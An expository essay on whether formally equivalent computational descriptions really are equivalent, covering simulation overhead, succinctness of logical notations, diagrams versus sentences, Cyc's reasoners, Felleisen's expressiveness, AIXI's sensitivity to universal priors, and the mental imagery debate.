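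Turing's universal machine also takes extra steps to imitate another machine. It has a fixed number of tapes, so it may have to store the contents of several of the other machine's tapes on one. If its head moves back and forth between the positions of the imitated heads, imitating T steps can take about T² steps. In 1966, Hennie and Richard Stearns found a faster method, which shifts the tapes' contents past a head that stays near one place and leaves gaps in them so that long shifts are rare. Imitating T steps then takes at most C × T × log T steps, where C depends on the imitated machine but not on its input. For a million steps, log T (to base 2) is about 20.

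### When a polynomial difference is small

A supporter of equivalence can reply that these differences are small by the standards of complexity theory. Ordinary models of a computer, including random access machines and Turing machines with any number of tapes, satisfy the extended Church-Turing thesis, which means they can simulate each other with the number of steps growing at most to a fixed power of the original. A problem with a polynomial-time algorithm on one of these models therefore has one on all of them, so theorists can define P, the class of such problems, without choosing a machine.

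This is a good reply when the alternative is exponential growth. Suppose one algorithm takes 17n steps and another takes 2ⁿ. For n = 100, the first takes 1,700 steps, and even a translation that squares this number gives fewer than three million. The second takes about 10³⁰ steps, which no computer could finish in a lifetime. Changing the machine does not affect which algorithm is usable.

The reply is less convincing for large inputs, such as the long palindrome that takes 16 years, or for a system that has to answer within a fraction of a second. P also contains problems that need n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, although according to the encyclopedia, natural problems in P tend to have algorithms with exponents of 2 or less. Low exponents make these problems easier, but they also mean that a translation that squares the running time can take far longer than the original computation.

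The reply also covers only machines that imitate each other's steps, and many descriptions are not machines. For example, a logical formula can specify which strings have odd parity without giving any steps for computing it. Two notations for formulas can express the same functions even though, for some functions, the shortest formula in one is exponentially longer than in the other. Translation into the longer notation then cannot always be fast, because just writing down the result can take exponential time.

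### Parity with 39 nodes or 524,288 terms

One common notation for such formulas is an "or of ands", or disjunctive normal form. For three bits a, b and c, odd parity looks like this, with ¬ for "not":

(a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c) ∨ (¬a ∧ b ∧ ¬c) ∨ (¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ c) ∨ (a ∧ b ∧ c)

Each term in brackets describes one string with an odd number of ones. Every term has to mention every bit, because a term that left out c, for example, would be true whether c was 0 or 1, and one of those two strings has an even number of ones. The formula therefore needs a separate term for each odd string. Half of all strings are odd, so 20 bits need 2¹⁹ = 524,288 terms. An "and of ors", or conjunctive normal form, needs the same number of clauses because it has to exclude each even string separately.

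An ordered binary decision diagram is a flowchart that tests the bits in a fixed order. Each decision node tests one bit and has one arrow for 0 and one for 1. Different paths may lead to the same node. For parity, the diagram needs one node for the first bit and two for each later bit, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count. For 20 bits, that makes 1 + 2 × 19 = 39 decision nodes, plus the two possible answers at the end. The diagram is the parity machine with its two states drawn again for each bit. The "or of ands" cannot record that the count so far is odd, so it needs a separate term for every combination of bits with an odd count. With 40 bits, the diagram has 79 decision nodes and the formula has about 550 billion terms.

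Darwiche and Marquis (2002) compared more than a dozen notations of this kind in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*. They give the number of terms for parity as 2ⁿ, which is twice the exact number, though both grow exponentially. They define notation A as at least as succinct as notation B if there is a polynomial p such that every formula of length m in B has an equivalent in A of length at most p(m). The definition only requires that this equivalent exists, and finding it may take a long time.

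Besides succinctness, the comparison covers which questions one can always answer in time polynomial in the length of the formula. Here are some of their results, with the size for parity added.

| Notation | Size for parity of n bits | Can it be true? | Is it always true? | How many inputs make it true? | Are two formulas equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" and "or" nested freely, with shared parts | proportional to n | no | no | no | no |
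| Or of ands | exponential | yes | no | no | no |
| And of ors | exponential | no | yes | no | no |
| Decision diagram with one fixed order | proportional to n | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| List of all inputs that make it true | exponential | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"No" means that no method is fast for every formula unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists think P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

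All five notations can express every function from a fixed number of bits to true or false. Free nesting is the most succinct but makes none of the four questions easy to answer, while a plain list makes all of them easy but can be enormous. Decision diagrams are a compromise between the two. For example, a program can count the inputs that make a diagram true by working backwards from the answers, calculating each node's count from the counts of the nodes below it.

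Darwiche and Marquis recommend first deciding which questions and operations an application needs, and then choosing the most succinct notation that makes them fast. They apply this mainly to knowledge compilation, in which a program spends a long time translating a formula once and then answers many questions about it quickly. The translated formula need not be readable, and they point out that some of the most useful notations are unsuitable for people to write or interpret.

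Although a decision diagram is much smaller than an "or of ands" for parity, Darwiche and Marquis also cite functions for which the formula is short and every decision diagram is exponentially large. A diagram's size also depends on the order of its tests. Suppose a diagram has to check whether each xᵢ equals yᵢ for 20 pairs. If it tests each x just before its partner, it has to keep track of only one bit at a time and needs 60 nodes. If it tests all the x's before any of the y's, it has to keep track of 20 bits at once and needs more than a million nodes. The one-tape machine had a similar problem with palindromes, because the symbols it had to compare were far apart.

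### A pulley problem in sentences and in a diagram

Psychologists have studied a similar difference in how people solve problems. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from either one is also quick and easy from the other.

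Their simplest example has two weights and three pulleys, A, B and C. The first weight hangs from one end of a rope that passes over pulley A, and the other end holds up part of the second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley C holds up the rest of the second weight. The task is to find how many times heavier the second weight is than the first if nothing moves.

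If the first weight is 1, the rope over pulley A pulls with a force of 1 on each side, so pulley A pulls with a force of 2 on the rope that holds it up. Two stretches of that rope hold up pulley C, so pulley C supports 4. The second weight hangs from pulley C and from the end of the first rope, so it weighs 4 + 1 = 5.

Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of simple statements, such as "weight 1 hangs from rope p", and counted how many items a program would have to examine if it searched the list in order. The seven steps of the solution required examining 138 items. The last step alone required 31, partly because the program had to check that no other rope held up the second weight. They then stored the same information by location, as in a diagram. The program had access to everything at its current location and could move to a neighbouring one. It solved the problem using the same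 laws of physics, with almost no search.

The numbers come from a model, not from measurements of people, and they depend on a very simple search method. The advantage also comes from indexing the information by location, and a list of sentences could be given the same kind of index. The example supports the claim that informationally equivalent representations can differ greatly in how much computation they require, but not the general claim that pictures are better than words.

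How much work a description takes to use also depends on the user. Larkin and Simon suggest that some physics students refuse to draw diagrams because they have not learned rules for making inferences from them. Someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic and English in Roman letters will struggle to read Russian in Roman letters, even though the words are the same. In *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences*, Waszek (2024) traces the distinction between informational and computational equivalence to a 1970s debate, which Simon hoped to resolve, about whether the mind contains picture-like representations.

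### Expressiveness against tractability

Logicians in AI faced the same problem when they asked what programs could infer from a body of knowledge. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, agreed with Hayes that one could regard frames and similar notations as parts of predicate logic, but thought it misleading to dismiss them for that reason. The more a language can express, the harder it can be to reason with, so a small part of predicate logic may be more useful than the whole.

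No method can settle every question in full predicate logic, so a theorem prover may run forever without reaching an answer. A mathematician with an open problem may be willing to let one run for months, but a robot that has to determine whether it is raining cannot wait that long.

Levesque and Brachman argued that the extra power of logic in AI is mostly the ability to leave things unspecified. In logic, we can state that Bill or George is Sue's parent without stating which. An ordinary database table can't record that. Suppose a university's table lists two computer science courses, numbers 248 and 373, and we treat the list as complete. A program can find how many there are by counting rows. Now suppose we also know that 148 or 149 or both are computer science courses, and that 373 is the only one with an odd number. Then 149 is not one of them, so 148 must be, and there are three. To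 find this answer, the program has to reason by cases instead of just counting rows.

A small addition to a language can make reasoning in it much harder. Levesque and Brachman studied how hard it is to decide whether one description is more general than another, as "person with at least two children" is more general than "person with at least three sons". They compared two simple frame languages, FL⁻ and FL. In FL⁻, one can combine conditions such as "has a friend" and "every friend is a doctor". FL adds one operator that narrows a relation, as in "every male friend is a doctor". An algorithm can solve the problem for FL⁻ in time proportional to the square of the length of the descriptions. For FL, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether one formula of "and", "or" and "not" implies another, and no known algorithm does that quickly in every case.

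The following example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a person meets two conditions:

- Every friend who has at least one lawyer among their children is a doctor.
- Every friend whose lawyer children are all rich is a doctor.

It follows that every friend of this person is a doctor. A friend with a lawyer child meets the first condition, and a friend without one meets the second, because "all their lawyer children are rich" is true when there are none. Neither condition alone covers every friend, so a program has to consider both cases. With more conditions of this kind, the number of combinations of cases can grow exponentially.

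Levesque and Brachman also found a description that becomes very long in predicate logic. Stating directly that there are a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way takes about 10²² clauses, because each pair of stars needs a clause stating that the two are different. A frame language with numbers needs only the twelve digits of 100,000,000,000. Hayes's translation of a frame into a formula of similar length therefore fails once frames can include numbers. Adding numbers and sets to the logic's vocabulary would make the statement short again, but a prover would then have to reason about them.

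Levesque and Brachman acknowledged that their results on time concern the worst case. Programs called SAT solvers look for an input that makes a formula true, which is one of the hard problems in the table above. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can quickly solve many examples with millions of variables, although they fail on some small ones. A proof that a language is intractable is therefore a reason to test it on typical questions, but not enough reason to reject it. Levesque and Brachman had already objected that nobody could say what a typical question was, so a designer could not promise that the robot would get its answer in time.

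### Cyc and its general theorem prover

Cyc has tested this trade-off since 1984, when Doug Lenat started the project to write down common sense in a form that a computer could reason with. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, report that it had taken about 2,000 person-years and contained tens of millions of handwritten rules and assertions.

Cyc began with frames, but its developers found they could not express enough in them. By the late 1980s, they were using CycL, a language that includes all of predicate logic and allows statements about other statements. In principle, one general theorem prover could have drawn every conclusion from what they wrote in CycL, but it was far too slow.

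The developers therefore kept CycL as the official statement of Cyc's knowledge and added other forms of the same knowledge, each with a special-purpose reasoner. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover would have to work through a chain of statements (Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States, and so on). One of the special reasoners stores all such chains in advance, so it can look up the answer in one step. Another balances chemical equations in a notation the developers made for the purpose. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023.

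The general theorem prover remained as a last resort. In a footnote, Lenat wrote that his team noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. They turned it off about ten years before the paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Lenat and Marcus call it a trap to assume that there would be just one representation for knowledge. Cyc is good evidence against the version of the equivalence argument about building systems, because a method that could in theory do the work of all the others turned out to do none of it. But Cyc also gives some support to Hayes, because its special forms are translations of statements in CycL, so there is a single account of what they all mean.

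These figures come from Cyc's founder, and outsiders cannot easily check them because the system is closed. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm and suggests that this secrecy may be one reason. The case shows how Cyc's developers sped up logical reasoning, but it does not show that writing down common sense by hand is a good way to build an intelligent system.

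### Felleisen's test for local changes

Programmers also care about how much of a program they have to change. Nearly all programming languages are Turing-complete, so Turing-completeness does not explain why adding a feature to one of them can make so much difference. In 1991, the computer scientist Matthias Felleisen proposed a stricter definition of expressive power. Under his definition, a language can express a new feature if programmers can replace each use of it with a fixed pattern of existing code, without changing the rest of the program or how the program behaves.

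Slides published by Papers We Love (2019) for a talk on Felleisen's paper give the "for" loop as an example. A programmer can replace a loop that runs some code for every value of i from a low number up to a high one with a "while" loop: set i to the low number, and while i is less than the high number, run the code and add 1 to i. This replacement doesn't depend on any other part of the program, so by Felleisen's definition, adding "for" to a language that already has "while" and variables does not make it more expressive.

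One can show that a feature adds power to a language by finding two pieces of code that behave the same in every program in the old language but differently in some program that uses the feature. The blog post *On the expressive power of programming languages* (2026), named after Felleisen's paper, gives an example. In a language where calling a function never changes anything else, applying a function f to 0 once always gives the same result as applying f to 0, ignoring the result, and applying f to 0 again. If the language gains variables that a function can change, f can add 1 to a counter each time it runs. The counter then ends at 1 with the first piece of code and at 2 with the second.

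The old language therefore has no local replacement for changeable variables. If it had one, we could use it to translate the program with the counter. The translation would leave the two pieces of code unchanged, because they do not use the new feature. The translated program would then still distinguish them, which no program in the old language can do.

A programmer can still count calls in the old language, since it is Turing-complete, but has to give f the current count as an extra input and make it return the new count along with its result. Every function that calls f must then pass the count along, and so must every function that calls those. The program may run just as fast, but what was a small change to one function now requires changing a large part of the program.

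The extra power also has a disadvantage. In a language without changeable variables, a programmer can always replace two identical function calls with one, but once the language has them, the programmer must first check whether the function changes anything. Felleisen's definition compares a language only with an extension of itself, so it does not rank two unrelated formalisms, such as Turing machines and predicate logic.

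### Equal up to a constant

In one part of computer science, the choice between universal machines seems to matter very little. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This length depends on the machine that runs the program, but only to a limited extent. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

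|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x on a universal machine U. By the invariance theorem, K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x, for any two universal machines U and V. The proof starts with the shortest program for x on V and puts an interpreter for V, written for U, in front of it. This gives a program for U that prints x and is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. Swapping U and V gives the bound in the other direction.

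The constant can still be large. A 10,000-bit interpreter makes almost no difference to the complexity of a string of a billion bits, but for strings of 100 bits, which ones count as simple could depend entirely on which of the two machines is used.

A similar result holds for prediction. Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the number of mistakes this predictor makes on a computable sequence of bits is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the universal machine therefore changes this limit only by a constant.

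Leike and Hutter showed that this result does not extend to agents that act. They studied AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but researchers have used it as a theoretical standard for intelligence. The choice of universal machine determines which programs are short, and therefore how much weight AIXI initially gives each environment.

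For almost any behaviour one likes, a bad choice of machine can make AIXI stick to it. Suppose we want AIXI to do nothing, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The construction goes as follows:

1. Define an environment called "hell". As long as the agent does nothing, its observations and rewards are just what AIXI would otherwise expect. If it ever does anything else, it gets a reward of 0 forever.
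2. Choose the universal machine so that hell has a weight of about 99% and all the other possibilities together have about 1%.
3. While AIXI does nothing, hell and the other possibilities predict the same observations, so no evidence ever lowers the weight of hell.
4. Acting can pay off only if AIXI is not in hell, so its expected value is at most about 0.01. As long as AIXI expects more than that from doing nothing, it does nothing.

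Solomonoff's predictor recovers from bad starting beliefs because it receives the next bit regardless of what it predicted. AIXI would have to act to discover that it is not in hell, but its beliefs prevent it from acting. The invariance theorem guarantees that the translation between two machines has a fixed length, but here a fixed difference in starting beliefs affects everything the agent does.

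For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter design a universal machine whose programs begin with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Every way of scrambling them is equally likely, so no action is better than any other and all behaviour counts as optimal. The choice of machine also affects a measure of intelligence that Hutter proposed with Shane Legg, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments. AIXI scores close to the minimum on some machines, and any computable way of behaving can score close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it.

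Leike and Hutter designed these machines to cause problems for the agent, and they describe the one that scrambles actions as unnatural. One could try to exclude such machines, for instance by allowing only those with a short translation into some reference machine, but Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that one then has to choose the reference machine. A more promising remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one possible environment at random, according to how likely it seems, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Such an agent will sometimes try the forbidden action and find out what happens.

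## The view that a system's internal organisation decides

Two programs can give the same answers with about the same amount of computation and still work differently inside. For example, one program can check whether a string has an odd number of 1s by flipping a single stored bit each time it reads a 1. Another can count the 1s in binary and report the last digit, which is 1 exactly when the count is odd. The second program does slightly more work, but it changes fewer than 2n digits in total for n ones, so the amount of computation gives little reason to care which program one has.

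The difference matters when something unusual happens. If a fault changes the third digit from the end of the count, the counter still reports the right parity, but a fault in the first program's only bit makes its answer wrong. Only the counter records how many 1s there have been so far. Some researchers conclude that the right description of a system matches its internal parts and steps, because these determine what happens when someone interrupts, damages or changes it.

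### Sloman's coexisting sub-states

The standard definition of computation covers whatever a Turing machine or its equivalent can generate. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman thought this definition was too general to explain minds. He argued in *Beyond Turing Equivalence* (1996) that many computations in this sense are only abstract structures, in which nothing happens. He wanted to start from machines whose internal states can vary independently, affect one another and play different causal roles. Some of these states would be like beliefs and others like desires.

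A thermostat is a very simple example. It stores a temperature reading and a setting, and either can change without the other. The reading is a little like a belief because it normally follows the room's temperature. The setting is more like a desire because the thermostat changes the room's temperature to match it.

Suppose another controller stores only one number from 1 to 100. Each number stands for a pair of one of ten readings and one of ten settings. The pairs are numbered in no particular order, and a table shows whether to turn on the heating for each number. This controller would switch the heating on and off at the same times as the thermostat. But a fault in the thermostat can freeze its reading without affecting its setting, while this controller has no separate reading to freeze. A description that gives only the inputs and outputs leaves out this difference.

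Sloman had much more complicated systems in mind. In the slides for a talk, *The Irrelevance of Turing machines to AI* (Sloman, 2003), he sketched a human-like design in which several kinds of process run at once. Reactive processes respond directly to the surroundings, deliberative ones make plans and consider their possible consequences, and "meta-management" monitors and redirects the others. An alarm system can interrupt all of them. Many facts about such a design concern what would happen in other circumstances, such as whether a loud noise would stop the planning. If nothing set off the alarm system, a design without one might behave in exactly the same way.

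Sloman (2002), in *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence*, noted that people who discuss AI without working on it often assume that it is based on Turing machines. He checked several popular AI textbooks and found that they hardly mentioned Turing machines. He traced computers to two older traditions, machines that automate physical processes and machines that perform abstract operations such as arithmetic, and thought that computers could have developed without Turing's mathematics. He also distinguished ballistic control from online control. In ballistic control, such as throwing a ball, one cannot correct an action after starting it. Online control, such as moving a hand to catch a ball, uses new information along the way. A function from one input to one output describes the throw much more naturally than the catch.

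Sloman's argument does not show that a Turing machine could not run his design. An ordinary computer with one processor can keep many processes going by switching between them, storing each one's state in memory until its next turn. A universal Turing machine could do the same on its tape, though much more slowly. The argument is more convincing as an objection to the "understanding" version of the equivalence argument. The universal machine's rules would be the same whether it ran his design or a tax program, so anyone who wanted to understand the design would have to look at how the program on the tape is organised.

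### Seven features and a toaster

Petters and Jung (2024) make this kind of objection in *We should only look for the Computational Mind...*. They accept the Church-Turing thesis and do not claim that any machine can compute a function that Turing machines cannot. But they point out that the thesis covers only what they call input-output computation, which takes a finite input, runs without interruption and may return a finite output. They list seven features that this kind of computation leaves out.

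| Feature | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | New input during the work, and memory of earlier exchanges | A program that changes its answers as it learns |
| Concurrency | Several processes running at once, perhaps at different speeds | Computers that exchange messages over a network |
| Continuity | Work that never reaches a final output | An operating system |
| Real time | How long things take, as well as their order | Recognising a double-click |
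| Richer input | Sensors and endless streams of data | A camera |
| Indeterminacy | True randomness | A hardware random number generator |
| Self-reflection | Programs that examine their own structure | Telling the call fun(7) from fun(3 + 4) |

Petters and Jung compare input-output computations to bricks. For some purposes it doesn't matter whether a brick is clay or concrete, but that doesn't make all houses equivalent. Houses also contain windows and pipes, and bricks can be arranged into an arch. Similarly, all the standard definitions of a computable function agree, but there is no agreed definition of what a network of communicating processes computes. Computer scientists have several notations for such networks, and the Church-Turing thesis cannot settle whether they are equally expressive.

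They say that each feature can increase expressive power without changing which functions are computable. Felleisen's test can show this for a clock. If two pieces of code return the same results at different speeds, only a program with a clock can tell them apart, so a language without a clock has no local replacement for one.

Similar claims by the computer scientists Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin, whom Petters and Jung cite, had already annoyed some theorists. In his blog post *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagined spending ten years attacking the Church-Turing thesis because Turing machines can't toast bread. The complaint would be true but uninteresting, because anyone who wants toast can connect the machine to a toaster and have it handle the toaster's internal logic, just as anyone who wants interaction can connect it to a keyboard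 or a network. Aaronson added that theorists who start from Turing machines have studied interactive proofs, communication protocols and networks for decades.

This reply works well for sensors, clocks and sources of randomness, which are devices that one can attach. It also works for interaction, up to a point. Suppose that a lamp changes between on and off at every press of a switch. One can describe each press with a finite function:

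new state = (old state + press) mod 2

Here 1 means "on" for the lamp and "pressed" for the switch, and "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2. A Turing machine can easily compute this function, but something else has to store the state, wait for the next press and run the function again. Aaronson would treat that as ordinary equipment around the computation. Petters and Jung would include it in the system that needs describing, especially if the system is an animal whose actions affect what it senses next.

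The two sides agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. In the comments on his post, Aaronson accepted that Turing machines fail to capture some fundamental aspects of computation satisfactorily. He doubted that any applied computer scientist was unaware of this, since they spend so much time arguing about programming languages. Another commenter, Vijay D'Silva, thought the two sides meant different things by "more" when they argued about whether there is more to computation than Turing machines. A Turing machine can simulate any interactive system, but the details of the encoding can hide everything a researcher wants to study.

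One example in the comments, from the computer scientist Neel Krishnaswami, involves more than convenience. Suppose a function receives two computations, either of which may answer yes, answer no or run forever. It has to return yes if at least one answers yes. If the function can read their code, it can alternate between them, running one step of each at a time. If it can only start a computation and wait for the answer, it may start one that never finishes and miss a yes from the other.

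Turing machines receive the code of an input function, so they can compute some functions that require inspecting that code. The lambda calculus cannot express these, because in it a function can use another function only by applying it. The two formalisms can compute the same functions from numbers to numbers, but not the same functions that take other functions as inputs. Giving the lambda calculus the code as data would remove the difference. What a system can do therefore depends partly on its organisation, specifically on whether it can inspect its components or only run them.

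Petters and Jung also apply their argument to John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Because the person understands none of the conversation, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Petters and Jung reply that his argument covers only programs a person could carry out in this way, and that some kinds of computation are outside that group. But the person could keep notes between questions and switch between several tasks, though not perform many steps at once or keep up with a fast machine. The reply therefore depends on whether speed and simultaneity matter for understanding, and the limited scope of the Church-Turing thesis does not show that they do.

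### Strong equivalence and the timing of steps

If internal organisation matters, researchers need a way to find out what it is. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted computer models of the mind to be strongly equivalent to the people they describe. A model of mental arithmetic, for example, would have to reach its answers, right or wrong, by the same steps as a person, with those steps built from the same basic operations.

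Pylyshyn called a system's fixed set of basic operations its functional architecture. One can't say what counts as a step without knowing this architecture. A calculator with a built-in circuit for multiplication can find 7 × 8 in one step, while a simpler device has to add 7 eight times. A program for either device may contain the instruction "multiply", but only the first device carries it out as a single step.

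Timing can give evidence about hidden steps. In the two parity programs, the counter's second 1 takes its count from 1 to 10 in binary, which changes two digits, and its eighth takes the count from 111 to 1000, which changes four. If each change takes the same time, the counter will take longer over the eighth 1 than over the second. The program with one bit goes from odd to even in both cases, so it should take the same time over both, and an observer could tell the programs apart without opening either device.

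Adding delays could not disguise the one-bit program, because to put them in the right places it would have to keep track of the count, and it would then no longer be a one-bit program. Timing is less helpful if both devices count and differ only in how they write the count down. Psychologists faced this harder problem in the 1970s, when they argued about mental images.

### Rotating objects in the mind

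In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing showed a solid object made of ten cubes joined face to face, with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, one drawing showed the same object as the other, turned by an angle between 0 and 180 degrees. In the other half, the objects were mirror images, so no rotation could make them match. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

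For pairs that showed the same object, the average response time rose in a nearly straight line with the angle between them, from about one second when the objects had the same orientation to a little over four seconds when they differed by 180 degrees. People seemed to be turning one object in their minds at about 60 degrees per second. They were about as fast when the rotation was in depth as when it was in the plane of the page, although a rotation in depth changes the drawing much more.

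Supporters of mental imagery, such as Allan Paivio and Stephen Kosslyn, took results like these as evidence that people store visual information in a spatial form. Others, including Pylyshyn, thought that the mind stores it as propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false, such as "the short arm is attached to the long arm at a right angle". The two sides disagreed about what kind of representation produces the experience of seeing something in the mind's eye, not about whether people have that experience.

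### Anderson's mimicry proof

The psychologist John Anderson had defended propositions, but he came to think that behavioural experiments could not settle the question. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that one can never test a representation alone. Nothing can be predicted from the theory that memory holds pictures until one says how the mind creates them, changes them and uses them to respond. A rival theory with a different representation can therefore yield the same predictions by assuming different processes.

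His proof describes a theory with three processes. E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, T changes one representation into another, and D turns a representation into a response. Suppose that a function f translates every representation in this theory into one of another kind. Different representations must have different translations, and there must be a computable function f⁻¹ that translates them back. One can then define the processes of a second theory as follows:

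E\*(S) = f(E(S))

T\*(J) = f(T(f⁻¹(J)))

D\*(J) = D(f⁻¹(J))

J stands for any representation in the second theory. The second theory changes J by translating it back, applying the original process T and translating the result forward again. So when the first theory goes from I to T(I), the second goes from f(I) to f(T(I)). The two theories correspond at every step, and they end with the same response because D\* translates the representation back before responding.

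Anderson applied this to a 1973 experiment by Lynn Cooper and Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. In his imagery theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of 1s and 0s, turns the grid by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored copy. In the propositional theory, the mind stores a list of the letter's lines, with their lengths, the angles between them and the direction of each important point from the letter's axis.

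Under the general recipe, the propositional theory would turn the list into a grid, rotate the grid slightly and turn it back into a list. This would change only the angles that record the letter's orientation, so the theory can change those directly, a few degrees at a time. It then takes as many steps as the imagery theory and predicts the same reaction times. Anderson thought assuming small changes to a number was no more arbitrary than assuming small turns of a picture.

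The proof also needs an assumption about time. When no shortcut exists, the second theory has to translate, take the step and translate again in the time that the first theory needs for the step alone. Anderson assumed that the second theory's operations could be fast enough, because too little was known about the brain to rule this out. This raises the problem of overhead again, because a translation that takes exponentially long would make the mimicry impossible in practice. In Anderson's examples, though, a simpler process was always available.

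Anderson still thought that theories of the mind could be tested, because many models make different predictions and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes all its mimics. He also considered evidence other than behaviour. A single propositional code for everything seemed simpler, since one set of laws could then cover both pictures and words, but separate codes might be more efficient. Programming languages had added special formats for arrays and strings because representing everything as lists was too slow, and Anderson thought that evolution might have favoured separate codes for pictures, words and propositions for a similar reason.

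### What timing and beliefs can still show

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) argued that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He objected, among other things, to the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. No such function connects the states of the parity programs, because one can work out from a count whether it is odd or even but can't recover the count from "even". The theorem therefore does not show that the one-bit program can mimic the counter, and their delays can distinguish them.

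Pylyshyn replied that a theory should explain the pattern of times, not merely be adjustable to fit it. Under the propositional theory of letter rotation, the mind could change the angle to zero in a single step, so the theory includes small steps only because the data require them. The imagery theory has the same problem, because a program can also calculate the upright grid in one operation. Either theory would explain the times only if the functional architecture allowed small turns but no large ones.

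Pylyshyn proposed a test called cognitive penetrability to find out what belongs to the architecture. A fixed basic operation should not change in a sensible way when a person's beliefs or goals change. If it does, the person's knowledge is probably producing the effect, and the theory has to explain it with further steps of reasoning.

Pylyshyn applied this test to another famous result. Kosslyn and his colleagues had asked people to memorise a map of an island and then imagine a speck moving from one place on it to another. People took longer when the places were further apart, as if they were scanning a real map. Pylyshyn pointed out that everyone knows longer journeys take longer, so people imagining a longer journey may take more time for that reason alone. When he and Liam Bannon asked people for the compass direction from one place on a memorised map to another, the time they took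 did not rise with the distance. If people could only get from one place to the other by scanning a spatial image, the effect should have remained when the task changed.

This is good evidence that the scanning times do not come from a fixed property of the mind's storage. It is weaker evidence for propositions, since people might have a spatial image that they can scan in more than one way. Shepard and Metzler's result is also harder to explain by what people know about journeys, because they asked people only whether two objects were the same and did not ask them to imagine a movement.

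Many cognitive scientists believe that computational states exist in the brain but do not correspond to particular types of brain state. The philosopher David Buller argues in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* that these beliefs conflict, because without such a correspondence the available evidence could not favour one computational model over another. If he is right, reaction times and tests of belief could not decide between models without evidence from neuroscience. Anderson had also thought that direct observation of the brain could in principle settle the question, but he doubted that it soon would. Even the finding that the two halves of the brain have different strengths did not settle it for him, because both halves could store propositions and use them for different tasks.

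Anderson's theorem limits the search for internal organisation less than it may seem to, because it gives the second theory a step for every step of the first. Anderson himself sympathised with people who felt that the difference between two such theories was almost meaningless. A psychologist who cannot tell whether the mind stores a grid or a list of angles may still learn that it passes through the orientations in between, which would be a fact about how the mind works.

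### Objections to conscious computers

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to whether a computer could be conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that computer. It sorts objections to this possibility by Marr's three levels, which it treats as inputs and outputs, algorithm, and physical hardware. It also sorts them by strength. Some objections challenge only computational functionalism, the view that a system's computational organisation determines whether it is conscious. Others describe practical obstacles to consciousness in digital computers, and the strongest imply that it is impossible.

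They classify 14 objections without taking a side, and they disagree among themselves about how good the arguments are. Here are five of the objections.

| Objection | Level | If it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Human insight goes beyond what any formal system can prove | Inputs and outputs | Digital consciousness is impossible |
| The necessary computation would take far too long | Inputs and outputs | Digital consciousness is unlikely in practice |
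| Interaction or parallel processing is necessary | Algorithm | Some definitions of functionalism are too narrow |
| The processing has to be analogue | Algorithm | Digital consciousness is impossible |
| Consciousness depends on physical causal structure | Hardware | Digital consciousness is impossible |

The equivalence theorems are most useful to people who think that the right inputs and outputs are enough for a mind. If a mind only needs to compute certain computable functions, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can have one. Someone who disagrees has to find something that people can do and computers can't. The first objection in the table is an attempt to do this using Gödel's theorem that no sufficiently strong, consistent formal system can prove its own consistency. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas argued that people can nevertheless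 see that many such systems are consistent, and that human thought therefore cannot be a computation.

The equivalence theorems settle less for someone who thinks that the algorithm matters. Campero and colleagues point out that translating a program from Turing's formalism to Church's does not preserve its method. They cite Petters and Jung on parallel processing, but they see it as a reason to define computation more richly rather than a serious objection to the possibility of conscious computers, since current AI systems already run in parallel and receive new input as they work.

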